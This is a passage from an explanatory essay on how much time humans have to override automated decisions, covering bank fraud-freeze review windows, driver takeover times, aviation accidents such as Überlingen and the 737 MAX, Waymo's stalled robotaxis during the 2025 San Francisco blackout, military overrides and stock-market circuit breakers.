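| Veto window | The action goes ahead | Sending a large payment that the AI considers safe |
| Action, then review | The action has already happened | Freezing a suspicious payment |

Gmail's "Undo send" feature holds an email for up to 30 seconds so that the sender can veto it. That is long enough to catch a wrong address but too short to help someone who regrets the message the next morning.

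A longer window catches more mistakes, but it also delays every correct decision. Suppose one in 100 of the large payments that the AI considers safe is a fraud that would cost £30,000, an expected loss of £300 per payment. A reviewer who looks at a payment in time always spots the fraud. Response times average 10 minutes and follow an exponential distribution, in which most responses are quick and a few are very slow. If each minute of delay costs the customer £1, the expected cost of a window of W minutes is

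300·e^(−W/10) + W.

The cheapest window is about 34 minutes, at £44 per payment. A 10-minute window costs about £120 and an hour-long one about £61. If reviewers recognised only half the frauds they looked at, the cheapest window would shrink to about 27 minutes, because each minute of waiting would prevent less fraud.

The figures are invented, but a real bank could measure its reviewers' response times and do the same calculation. It would need the whole distribution of times, because the average doesn't show how many reviewers respond too late.

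### How quickly drivers take back control

Researchers have measured human response times especially thoroughly in drivers who must take back control of an automated car. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Take-over time was counted from an alert or the appearance of a hazard until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button.

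The average was 2.72 seconds, during which a car at 130 km/h travels almost 100 metres. The studies provided 520 averages for different groups and conditions, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. Because each of these figures is an average, the spread understates how much individual drivers vary.

Distraction slows a person's response most when it occupies the hands. Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds on average, while a visual task that left the hands free added 0.29 seconds. In a separate experiment, members of the same team found that moving the arms back to the controls took longer than perceiving and understanding the alert.

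Drivers also got faster with practice, taking over about a second sooner the second time, so experiments with repeated trials may underestimate how long people take on an ordinary drive.

Some of the slowness was voluntary. The group that took almost 20 seconds had a 60-second countdown, and in general people took longer when they had more time. They might check the mirrors or adjust their seat first. A slow average therefore doesn't prove that drivers can't respond faster.

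Reviews differ on how much alerts help. Zhang and colleagues found that an alert saved 0.58 seconds compared with none, while the *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, reports a 64.7% reduction. In the few studies that compared types of alert, people responded about 1.4 seconds sooner to sound or vibration than to a visual signal alone.

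UN Regulation 157 sets the timing for returning control to the driver in cars that drive themselves on motorways. When the driver needs to take over, the car issues a "transition demand" and keeps driving. It must make the warning more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car starts slowing to a stop, but no sooner than ten seconds after the demand began.

Ten seconds is more than three times the average takeover time, but the average is a poor guide to safety. Zhang and colleagues point out that crashes depend on the slowest drivers, such as one who has fallen asleep. The averages also leave out participants who never responded, and nearly all the studies used simulators. A quick response can also be dangerous, because drivers in a hurry sometimes brake or steer too hard.

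Under the regulation, the car must be able to stop without the driver's help if the driver is slow to respond. At 130 km/h, the car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds. If it then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the usual upper limit for this manoeuvre, it needs another nine seconds and about 160 metres to stop. The car therefore has to issue its takeover demand more than half a kilometre before a planned event, such as the end of the permitted road.

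Other rules shorten the time the driver needs. The car must monitor signs of availability, such as blinking or head movements, and demand a takeover if a warning fails to rouse the driver within 15 seconds. Films on the car's own screen have to stop when the demand begins. (A film on the driver's phone will carry on, and a phone is just the kind of device that slows people down.)

The ten seconds are not guaranteed, because the car may begin its stop immediately after a severe failure. If the driver tries to switch the system off during an emergency manoeuvre, the car may delay the switch-off until the risk of a collision has passed. A driver who looks up mid-swerve has hardly any time to understand why the car is swerving.

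### Fighter jets, Überlingen and the 737 MAX

In 2014 the US Air Force began fitting F-16 fighters with a system that pulls the jet up when it is about to hit the ground. The system compares the predicted flight path with a terrain map and waits until an alert pilot would already have acted. It then rolls the jet upright and climbs. The pilot can cancel the manoeuvre.

During a training flight over Arizona in 2016, a student pilot blacked out in a hard turn and the jet went into a steep dive. The instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. The jet's automated system had already begun to pull out of the dive when the student regained consciousness.

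A longer warning would have been useless because an unconscious pilot can't notice it. The system had to act first to work in the time available. Waiting until the last moment to intervene also protects the pilot's authority, since pilots who fly low on purpose would soon want to switch off a system that kept interrupting them. The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots.

On 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane collided over Überlingen in southern Germany. Instructions came from two sources, and there was too little time to reconcile them. The planes had been on course to collide at about 36,000 feet. The Swiss controller was covering two workstations alone, and maintenance work had disabled the visual warning that should have alerted him to the conflict.

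Forty-three seconds before the collision, the air traffic controller told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the collision-avoidance computers on the two aircraft issued coordinated instructions for the Russian crew to climb and the DHL crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the DHL crew followed the computer, so both aircraft descended. All 71 people on board died.

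The controller's instruction would have been good a minute earlier. By the time he gave it, a faster system was about to act on fresher data, and he had no display showing its advice. Nobody could settle the disagreement in 36 seconds. The crews needed a rule in advance, but the ones they had were inconsistent. International rules now clearly require pilots to follow the collision-avoidance computer even if a controller tells them to do the opposite.

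Boeing's designers overestimated how quickly 737 MAX pilots would respond. A system called MCAS could push the plane's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail, and it relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the oncoming air. In its safety analysis, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a wrong activation and start to counter it within about four seconds. A US congressional committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic.

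A false sensor reading activated MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018. The captain countered it with the electric trim switch on his control wheel more than 20 times. This worked each time, but MCAS could activate again five seconds after he let go of the switch. A shaking control column and conflicting speed and altitude readings also made it harder for the crew to work out the cause. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

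Five months later, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 knew about MCAS. As Boeing recommended, they cut the power to the stabiliser motor, about 35 seconds after the first wrong activation. By then the nose was trimmed well down, and the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the manual wheel and correct the trim. They switched the power back on, MCAS activated again, and all 157 people on board died.

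Both crews had the authority to override MCAS and used it. On the first flight each override soon expired, and on the second the crew stopped MCAS too late to reverse what it had done. A designer who tests only whether a pilot can press the right switch in time will miss both problems.

### How waiting grows

In an office, a case often waits for a reviewer far longer than the review itself takes. Suppose the bank's AI freezes 1,000 payments a day and each takes six minutes to review. That is 100 hours of work. Fifteen staff who each review for seven hours provide 105 hours, which looks like enough.

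But freezes don't arrive at even intervals, and some reviews take longer than others. When several freezes arrive together, some have to wait, and a team with little spare time is slow to catch up. The table uses a standard queueing formula, which assumes that freezes arrive at random during the seven hours and that review times follow an exponential distribution with an average of six minutes.

| Freezes per day | Hours of work | Average wait before review |
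|---|---|---|
| 900 | 90 | About 1 minute |
| 1,000 | 100 | About 7 minutes |
| 1,040 | 104 | About 40 minutes |
| 3,000 | 300 | Keeps growing |

A 4% rise in freezes, from 1,000 to 1,040, makes the wait about six times as long. These are long-run averages, and the 40-minute wait would take weeks to build up. A manager might therefore add a small new category of freezes, see no problem in the first few days and conclude that the team could cope.

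If the volume triples to 3,000 cases in a day, perhaps because of a wave of fraud or a faulty update, the problem is obvious by the evening. The staff can review 1,050 cases, which leaves 1,950. Even if the volume returns to normal the next morning, the team can review only 50 extra cases a day and needs 39 working days to clear the backlog.

The staff could get through all 3,000 cases in a day by spending about two minutes on each instead of six. That would leave no time to phone customers, and staff would be strongly tempted to rubber-stamp decisions. The bank would do better to sort the queue by deadline, so that a house deposit due at two o'clock comes before a larger payment that can wait until Friday. It could also keep trained staff in other departments on call.

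Adding a confirmation step to an automated process creates a queue, even if each confirmation takes only seconds. Requests normally arrive independently, and a small team can handle them. But a single event that affects every machine can trigger requests from all of them at once.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the city, had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. But in some cases a car would send a remote worker a request to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and wait for the answer.

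Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities regulator a timeline. The first lights went dark at about noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 3 pm the company began to recall cars because some of its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm requests rose far above normal and answers slowed, and some cars stood still at dark junctions while they waited. At about 5:55 pm the company suspended its service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or recall them to their depots.

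Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the remote workers only advise the cars, whose software may reject the advice. But a car that won't move until it gets advice still depends on how quickly a person answers.

The typical one-way signal delay is only about 150 milliseconds for workers in the United States and 250 for those abroad, so the long waits must have come from the queue. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That ratio can work as long as few cars need help at once.

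Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its service was new and had not yet adapted them to the size of its fleet, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions where the traffic lights were out that Saturday.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area, and Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some of these stops were in ordinary traffic rather than at dark traffic lights. The SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, probably confusing the number of stops with the number of cars. It also reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation.

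Stopping to wait for a person is usually cautious for a single car at a quiet junction, but it causes harm when many cars do it at once in a city with no traffic lights. The confirmation step required approval before action, which is a good choice only when inaction is safe.

Staff also had to recover at least 63 cars by hand to clear the streets. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so people might have to free them in a particular order. In that case, answering requests one at a time, as they arrive, could fail even with enough workers.

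Waymo has since added an alert for surges in requests and a way to mark a whole area as blacked out. Cars in that area no longer have to ask for confirmation at dark traffic lights, a company director told city politicians in March (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This removes a human check when conditions are unusual, but it is probably still an improvement, given how many dark junctions the cars had already crossed. If the software has a flaw in how it handles dark junctions, however, every car in the area will have it, and nobody will be checking each crossing.

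The police and fire services also need a quick way to move a driverless car. Waymo cars contributed to gridlock again in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to see the fireworks. *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) quotes a letter in which the mayor cited reports that manual overrides for public safety staff "did not work as designed".

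No common standard sets how long a robotaxi may wait for help. Senator Markey's office found that signal delays differed between companies, which suggested that each company was deciding for itself how much delay was unsafe. A limit on signal delay alone would not have helped in San Francisco. A useful standard would cover the whole wait, including time in the queue, and require companies to test that wait with a large part of the fleet requesting help at once.

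### Time pressure in war

When Waymo marks a district as blacked out, it makes one decision for the fleet instead of hundreds for individual cars. Michael Santoro wants a similar shift in military AI. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he calls attempts to fix problems through real-time overrides "structurally fragile".

He means that better training won't solve the problem. In traffic management or routine policing, he argues, people can often see an error, tolerate a delay and revisit the decision. In combat, the time to decide shrinks as the stakes rise. The operator can process less information than the system, and different operators under stress will judge the same case differently, so the override is least reliable where a mistake would do the most harm.

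In March 2003, during the Iraq war, the software of an American Patriot missile battery classified a returning British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. British investigators found that the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing both airmen aboard. The crew had the authority to hold fire, but they had little time and few means of finding out that the software was wrong. The investigators also blamed the crew's training and the battery's poor communications, so lack of time was only part of the explanation.

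The main reply to Santoro is that many military decisions take far longer than a minute. A commander deciding whether to start an operation, or to let a battery fire automatically, may have hours to gather information the system may lack, such as which friendly aircraft are due back and who has moved into the area.

Somebody must also be able to end an operation when its purpose has gone, even if nothing has malfunctioned. If the two sides agree a ceasefire while autonomous weapons are still searching for targets, the weapons may be working exactly as designed, so an operator who is watching only for malfunctions has no reason to stop them.

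Santoro doesn't deny this, since he objects to last-minute overrides of single decisions. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) make a related distinction in *Keeping an Eye on AI* between real-time oversight, in which people correct single outputs, and systemic oversight, in which they look at patterns over days or weeks and redesign or retrain the system. A commander's veto over an operation falls between the two.

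Time is also limited for overriding slower decisions. An order to stop has no effect until it reaches the weapons, and an enemy may be jamming the radio. One solution is to let the permission to attack expire after, say, 30 minutes unless the commander renews it. If the link fails, the attacks stop when the permission expires. This suits weapons that search for targets, but it would be dangerous for a ship under missile attack, whose defences have to keep working.

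### Time created by law

Rule-makers can sometimes choose how much time is available for an override. Stock exchanges, for instance, pause trading for several minutes after a steep fall in prices. Since 30 October 2024, British law has given banks extra time to check suspicious payments.

Banks normally have to complete a transfer by the end of the next business day. Under the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024, a bank that has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud may take up to four business days from receiving the order, if it needs the time to contact the customer or someone else, such as the police. It must establish those grounds by the end of the next business day. By then it must also normally tell the customer about the delay, the reasons for it and anything they need to do. The bank is liable for any interest or charges the customer incurs because of the delay.

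Holding a payment for up to four days, when it would otherwise arrive in seconds, gives a clerk time to phone the customer before any harm is done. It also gives a customer under pressure from a scammer time to talk to a relative. But the delay could also make an honest buyer lose a house, and the bank couldn't undo that by paying the buyer's charges. The bank should therefore treat four days as the maximum and set shorter deadlines for urgent payments.

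The deadlines also limit the bank's backlog. Suppose the number of freezes triples to 3,000 for a day, the staff work through them in order, and the bank relies on a clerk to establish the grounds for suspicion. The staff review 1,050 payments on each of the first two days, so 900 miss the deadline for establishing grounds. If the volume stays that high, the last payment frozen on the third day has 5,850 cases ahead of it or under review. That is more than five days' work, so the bank would also miss the four-day limit.

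## Stock-market circuit breakers as a worked case

A circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading automatically when prices move by a set amount. Unlike a bank, which needs grounds for suspicion to hold up a payment, a stock exchange can stop all trading on the basis of that single number. American exchanges have had circuit breakers since 1988, so there is a long public record of how they have worked.

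In a trading halt, an automatic rule stops all traders and their programs from trading, whereas at the bank a person may overrule a machine's decision. The rule is a hard block for the traders. The human authority lies with whoever chose the threshold months or years earlier, much as Santoro wants commanders to settle a weapon's limits before the battle.

### How a halt runs in the United States

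The exchanges compare the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, with its closing value on the previous trading day. If it closed at 5,000, trading halts when it falls to 4,650, and the later thresholds are 4,350 and 4,000.

| Level | Fall in the index | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 2 | 13% | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
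| 3 | 20% | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

The first two levels can each halt trading only once a day. If the index falls 7%, recovers after the halt and falls 7% again, trading continues unless the decline reaches 13%. The 3:25 p.m. cut-off probably exists because a later halt would leave very little time to reopen before the normal 4 p.m. close.

Individual shares have their own limits, which stop trades outside a price band. For most large companies, the band extends 5% above and below the share's average price over the previous five minutes, so a share that has averaged $100 can trade only between $95 and $105. If the price reaches the edge of the band and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. The bands are wider for smaller companies and very low-priced shares, and for many shares they double in the last 25 minutes of the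 day.

The exchanges write these rules, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, must approve them. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2021) sets out the New York Stock Exchange's case for making the current thresholds permanent and describes the four halts of March 2020 almost second by second. The SEC accepted the exchange's case the following year.

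On 18 March 2020, the exchange saw that a halt was likely and opened a conference call with other exchanges and regulators. The index crossed the 7% threshold at 12:56:17 p.m. Automatic messages then halted trading in more than 9,000 shares and similar securities, and the options markets halted about 900,000 types of contract.

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where futures on the index trade, did not receive those messages. Its staff heard about each halt on the call and manually stopped trading about a minute later, which is a long delay for a trading program. Around 4,400 contracts changed hands in these gaps during the four halts.

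During the halt, traders could enter and cancel orders on most exchanges, but no shares changed hands. Auctions began at 1:11:17 p.m., exactly 15 minutes after the halt began. In an auction, the exchange collects the waiting orders for a share and looks for the one price at which the most shares can trade. This lets trading restart at a price that reflects everyone's orders, not just the first to arrive.

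Officials can also stop trading on their own judgement. The chief executive of the New York Stock Exchange may suspend it in the public interest, though the board must approve a long suspension. The SEC can suspend trading in a single stock for up to ten business days, or on a whole exchange for up to 90 days if the president does not object. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the stock exchanges stayed closed until 17 September, although no price move had triggered a halt.

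Nobody at an exchange can cancel an automatic halt. The SEC could in principle suspend the rule by emergency order, but it would have to do so within 15 minutes. Officials therefore have discretion to add a halt but almost none to remove one, an arrangement that would also have suited the packing line.

Removing discretion saves time and also shields officials from pressure and suspicion of favouritism. An official who could cancel a halt would face angry calls from investors who stood to lose money, and every decision would look like a favour to somebody. A fixed rule avoids this, but it treats a panic, a typing error and justified alarm about a pandemic in the same way. People have to work out for themselves, during the halt, whether the new price is wrong.

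### How experience changed the thresholds

On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell by almost 23%. A presidential commission recommended trading halts, and the exchanges introduced them the next year.

The exchanges defined the thresholds in points instead of percentages, which turned out to be a mistake. The first threshold was 250 points, or about 12% of the index in 1988. By 1997 they had raised it to 350, but the index had more than tripled, so a much smaller percentage fall was enough to stop trading.

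That happened on 27 October 1997. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) recounts that a fall of 350 points, only 4.54%, halted trading for 30 minutes at 2:36 p.m. When trading resumed, prices fell quickly until the decline reached the second threshold of 550 points, and the market closed early at 3:30. The market stabilised the next day. The exchanges then switched to percentages, with much wider thresholds of 10%, 20% and 30%. The old rule had tightened as prices rose, though nobody in 1988 had decided that a 4.54% fall should stop the market. Citigroup's pandemic limit similarly stayed loose because nobody reviewed it.

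The wider thresholds had the opposite problem. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow fell to about 9% below its previous close, with most of the drop coming within minutes, and then largely recovered. Shares in some well-known companies briefly traded for a cent. The market-wide breaker did not trigger because the fall never reached 10%.

A much smaller safeguard did act at 2:45:28 p.m., when an automatic rule at the CME paused trading in the main index future for five seconds. Prices steadied and began to rise. The pause interrupted the programs that were trading with one another and gave new buy orders a chance to arrive. It can't have helped by giving people time to think, because nobody can read the news or telephone a client in five seconds.

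American exchanges responded to the flash crash with trading pauses for single shares, which later became the price bands. In 2012 the SEC approved the present thresholds for halting the whole market, which are falls of 7%, 13% and 20% in the broader S&P 500. These thresholds would have triggered a halt during the flash crash.

Their first real test came in March 2020, as the COVID pandemic spread.

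| Date | Index crossed the 7% threshold | Fall at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | 12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | 5.2% |

On three of the four days, the market closed below the level at which it had halted. These further falls don't by themselves mean the halts failed, because the pandemic had made many companies less valuable, and keeping their shares at the old price would have been misleading. The market didn't fall far enough to trigger a second halt on any of the four days. A working group of exchanges and industry advisers concluded that the halts had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm.

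The exchanges were partly assessing their own rule. Their technical evidence is stronger, since they could check whether every share stopped and restarted on time. It is much harder to tell whether prices would have swung more without the halts, because there was no similar day without a halt for comparison. The index rose soon after the first halt and then fell again, while after the fourth it fell further before recovering.

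The halt on 16 March came one second after the market opened, before most of the shares in the index had completed their opening auctions. It can hardly have interrupted a panic on the exchange, because almost no trading had taken place. Selling pressure had built up overnight in the futures market, where a separate limit stopped prices from falling more than 5%. While futures were stuck at that limit, traders could not tell from their prices how much lower shares were likely to open. The CME later widened the overnight limit to 7%.

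An earlier task force also asked for a backup measure in case the S&P 500 became unavailable. The circuit breakers depend on that one number, much as the computers on Qantas Flight 72 depended on their air-data units.

### China's four days and the magnet effect

After a crash in 2015, China's regulator introduced a market-wide circuit breaker that was in force for four trading days. It halted trading for 15 minutes when the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, fell 5%, and closed the market for the day when the index fell 7%.

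On 4 January 2016, the first day of the new rule, the market hit the first threshold, halted for 15 minutes, and hit the second after seven more minutes of trading. On 7 January it hit both again, and the session lasted about half an hour, including the halt. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

The Chinese thresholds were only two percentage points apart, compared with six between the first two American ones. Anyone who wanted to sell after the first halt knew they might have only a few minutes to do so. Economists call this the magnet effect. As a price nears a threshold, the prospect of a halt makes the price more likely to reach it.

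Chen and colleagues built a mathematical model of how this can happen even when traders are calm and the market has no other flaws, and later published it in 2024 with a fourth economist, Hao Xing. The model has two kinds of investor, and the kind more optimistic about the market borrows money to buy extra shares. This is reasonably safe while the market is open, because the optimist can sell a few shares whenever the price drops.

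If the market closes, the optimist can't sell, and the shares might lose so much value that the optimist can't repay the loan. In the model, the optimist therefore pays off all debt by the time trading stops. The pessimist has to be willing to hold the shares the optimist sells, so their price must be one the pessimist considers fair.

For example, if optimists value a share at $100 and pessimists value it at $90, the price in an open market is roughly the average of the two, weighted by each group's wealth. If optimists hold 90% of the wealth, the share costs about $99. When the halt begins, the price has to fall to $90, whichever group is wealthier. If each group held half the wealth, the price would fall only from $95 to $90. The distortion is therefore larger when pessimists hold less of the wealth.

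Because everyone can anticipate this, the optimist starts selling before the price reaches the threshold. The selling lowers the price and makes it more volatile, which brings the halt closer.

A rough calculation shows why the effect is strongest at a middling distance. Suppose a price wanders at random, without a trend, and let σ be the standard deviation of its movement over the rest of the day. The chance that it touches a threshold at distance d before the close is

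2·(1 − Φ(d/σ)),

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable is below x. In the table, the prospect of a halt raises σ from 1 to 1.5 percentage points. These figures are invented, and in the actual model the increase in volatility changes with the distance.

| Distance to the threshold | Chance of a halt if σ = 1 | Chance if σ = 1.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 0.006% | 0.8% | 0.8 points |
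| 1 point | 31.7% | 50.5% | 18.8 points |
| 0.1 point | 92.0% | 94.7% | 2.7 points |

Either way, a halt is unlikely far from the threshold and almost certain very close to it. Chen and colleagues' model gives the same pattern. In their model, a breaker also makes extremely large daily price swings rarer but medium-sized ones more common. A regulator could therefore find evidence for success or failure depending on which swings it counted.

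They advise regulators to be careful with old data. If an exchange looks at years without a breaker and finds that the market fell 5% on, say, three days, it may expect three halts over a similar period. The breaker changes how people trade, so there will probably be more halts than that. A threshold chosen this way could easily be too tight.

The evidence from real markets is mixed. A 2004 study by Goldstein and Kavajecz found that traders in New York hurried to trade before the 1997 closure. A 2003 study of Taiwan's daily limits on single shares, by Cho and colleagues, found that prices rose faster as they neared the upper limit, but found only weak signs that they fell faster near the lower one. The breaker may not have been the only cause of China's two early closures, because there was also bad economic news that week and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. Chinese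 shares kept falling for much of January after the regulator withdrew the breaker.

The American halts of March 2020 did not lead to a rush towards the second threshold, a 13% fall, although the market came within about one point of it on 16 March. (The last slide that afternoon came after the 3:25 cut-off, when a 13% fall would no longer have halted trading.) One reason may be that a 15-minute halt is much less frightening than a closure. The model assumes that the market stays shut for the rest of the day, which fits China's second threshold far better than the first American one.

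### When a halt leaves people better off

In the model, a circuit breaker makes investors worse off because it stops them from sharing risk through trading. During a halt, someone who can't afford a loss can't sell to someone who can. Chen and colleagues assume a market without flaws to isolate this harm. A full assessment would also need to include the benefits of circuit breakers, which depend on the flaws they leave out.

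One such flaw is forced selling. When shares fall, a lender may make a borrower sell immediately at any price, which pushes prices down further and forces the next borrower to sell. A pause can give borrowers time to find cash. Another flaw is missing information. If traders can't tell whether a fall comes from real news or a faulty program, a pause lets them find out, and buyers may return once they know.

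A halt tends to help when it stops trades that people were forced into or would regret half an hour later, and to hurt when it stops trades they would still want after thinking about them. Choosing a threshold is hard because both kinds of trade lower the index in the same way.

One proposal is to trigger halts on volatility instead of price. A 7% fall over five hours gives everybody time to react, whereas the same fall in four minutes suggests that buyers have disappeared or that programs are reacting to one another. A volatility trigger would halt only the second. It might also weaken the magnet effect, because gradual selling would no longer bring the market closer to a fixed threshold.

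A volatility trigger might well have let trading continue on 18 March 2020, when the market began dropping at around 10:45 a.m. and took more than two hours to reach the threshold. On 16 March there was only one second of trading before the halt from which to measure volatility, so the rule would have needed some other measure for the opening.

Traders can calculate volatility too, and might rush to sell as it neared the new limit. A volatility rule could also miss a long, damaging fall with no sudden drop. The price bands for single American shares already respond partly to speed, because they follow the average price over the last five minutes. They show that an exchange can measure speed reliably, but not that a speed trigger would be better for a whole market.

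### South Korea in 2026

South Korea has tested a fixed threshold more heavily than any other country this year. Besides ordinary circuit breakers, its exchange uses a "sidecar", which stops program trading (computers buying or selling whole baskets of shares) for five minutes. On the main market, the KOSPI, the sidecar takes effect when the price of index futures moves at least 5% from the previous close and stays there for a minute. It stops programs from buying after a rise and from selling after a fall, while other investors can keep trading.

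The KOSPI had 49 sidecars in 2026 up to 23 September, compared with 26 in 2008, during the global financial crisis (Im, *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?*, 2026). Kosdaq, the market for smaller companies, had 32, compared with 19 in 2008. By 25 November the KOSPI's total had reached 62, more than the 60 of the previous 24 years combined (Edaily, *하루 만에 4700선 밀린 코스피…올해 사이드카, 24년치 넘었다*, 2026). Both markets had another on 4 December (Edaily, *코스피·코스닥 동반 매도 사이드카…5~6%대 급락 중*, 2026), bringing the KOSPI's total to at least 63.

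Full halts have become common too. On 6 November, three minutes after the market opened, trading stopped for 20 minutes because the KOSPI had fallen more than 8%. It was the exchange's tenth circuit breaker of the year, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026).

The critics' best evidence is that prices kept falling after some of the sidecars. On 28 and 29 July, a sidecar stopped programs from selling, but the decline continued until a full circuit breaker halted the market. The Korea Times' *KRX issues buy-side sidecar amid KOSDAQ's sharp increase* (2026) describes the same sequence on Kosdaq on 15 October. The next day, prices rose so fast that a sidecar stopped programs from buying.

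*Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (Lee, 2026) reports several explanations from critics: orders may pile up during the five-minute stop and flood in afterwards, the stop is too short to change anyone's mind about what shares are worth, and investors may hurry to place orders as the threshold approaches (the magnet effect). A financial official told Lee that frequent use had weakened the sidecar as a safeguard. Frequent pop-ups had weakened Citigroup's soft warnings in a similar way.

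One defender, the economist Shin Se-don, sees the falls as an inevitable correction after prices had risen too far. *올해만 68번 울렸다* (Park, 2026) reports that the Korea Exchange argues the sidecar's real purpose is to stop shocks in the futures market from spreading to shares, and has resisted calls for immediate abolition. On that view, a further fall in share prices doesn't prove that the sidecar failed, since investors may simply have wanted to sell.

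A fixed threshold is extremely sensitive to market volatility, so the number of sidecars doesn't settle the argument. If daily price changes followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.25%, a move of 5% or more would happen about once in 60 years. If the standard deviation doubled to 2.5%, it would happen about 11 times a year. Real markets have far more extreme days than a bell curve predicts, so once in 60 years is much too rare an estimate, but a doubling of volatility can still turn an emergency measure into a routine one.

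A better test would compare days when futures stayed beyond the 5% line for just over a minute with days when they moved back just before the minute was up. Market conditions would be similar, but only the first group would have a sidecar. If prices were no calmer afterwards in that group, the exchange would have good reason to drop the rule. With more than 60 sidecars in one year, South Korea may now have enough cases to try this.

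The United States introduced a sidecar in 1988 but abandoned it in 1999, after the SEC found that trading halts could make it harder for the market to arrive at accurate prices. In Hong Kong, if a large company's share price is about to move too far from its level five minutes earlier, trading continues for five minutes within a limited price range. Like a bounded change to a forecast, this limits the size of the movement without preventing it.

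South Korea doesn't appear to have changed the sidecar rule by early December. The government has instead tried to reduce some of the pressure on prices. In July it tightened the rules on products that let investors place magnified bets on single companies, such as Samsung Electronics. The changes included a ban on new listings and a minimum deposit of 30 million won (Park, 2026, *금융위 "삼전·닉스 레버리지 변동성 주범 아냐"*). The regulator denied that the products were the main cause of the volatility.

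*증시 급락에 과도한 반대매매 막는다* (Song, 2026) reports that on the day of the November halt, the government gave brokers a three-month waiver from their duty to maintain a set level of collateral on loans to investors. The aim was to prevent excessive forced selling. The waiver may help an investor who needs several days to find cash more than a five-minute halt would, but it also leaves brokers with riskier loans if prices keep falling.

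### What carries over to AI decisions

A bank could build a circuit breaker for its fraud AI. Suppose the AI normally freezes 1,000 payments a day, and managers decide that it must stop if the number passes 1,500. If a faulty update tripled the number of freezes, the rule would stop the AI before the backlog grew too large for the staff to handle. As on the stock exchange, managers would set the limit during a calm period, so that no one could change it under pressure.

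But the limit would miss an AI that had started freezing every payment to a new housing charity. That might add 12 freezes to the usual 1,000, far less than the normal day-to-day variation. On the other hand, a real wave of fraud could triple the number of freezes, which would trigger the limit and switch the AI off when the bank needed it most.

Investors in a market worry about the price, which everyone can see. The number of freezes is only an indirect sign of whether they are right, and the bank may not learn for weeks which ones were wrong. It could track several measures, such as the share of freezes that staff release or the number of complaints from each group of customers. These would reveal more kinds of error, but most would be available later than a share price is.

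Stopping is also simpler for an exchange than for the bank. During a halt, investors keep their shares and can't trade for 15 minutes. That can cost them money, but everyone knows what happens during a halt. The bank's managers have to choose a fallback as well as a limit, because halting the AI could let every payment through or hold them all up. For instance, they might hold payments above £10,000 for a clerk, let smaller ones through, and accept some extra fraud until the AI is running again.

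The restart differs even more. An exchange can reopen automatically after 15 minutes because the auction gathers fresh decisions from thousands of people with money at stake, but an AI system with a faulty update will still have the fault 15 minutes later. Someone at the bank needs to find the cause, which may take an hour or a week, so the breaker should stay tripped until a manager has evidence that the problem is fixed. If several banks use the same supplier's AI, they also need a way to warn each other, as the American exchanges do on their conference call. Otherwise one bank may find the fault and stop its system while the others keep using theirs.

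Fixed limits can change behaviour at a bank too. A thief who learns that payments below £10,000 go through while the AI is off will send £9,900. Managers can make this harder by keeping the exact figure secret or varying it, which a stock exchange can't easily do because investors expect to know the rules in advance.

An automatic limit therefore can't replace the managers' power to suspend the AI on their own judgement, just as the head of an exchange can suspend trading when no threshold has been crossed.

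## Reversing a decision after it has taken effect

Switching off a faulty AI prevents new mistakes but doesn't correct old ones. Correcting those requires reversing decisions that have already taken effect, which is harder than halting a decision in progress because other people may have relied on the outcome by then.

Suppose a share normally worth $40 briefly falls to $15 because of a computer fault. A trader who knows nothing about the fault buys 1,000 shares at that price and resells them minutes later for $38 each, a gain of $23,000. The exchange then cancels the first trade but lets the second stand. The trader gets the $15,000 back but still owes the second buyer 1,000 shares, and has to buy them at $40. The trader loses $2,000 despite having done nothing wrong.

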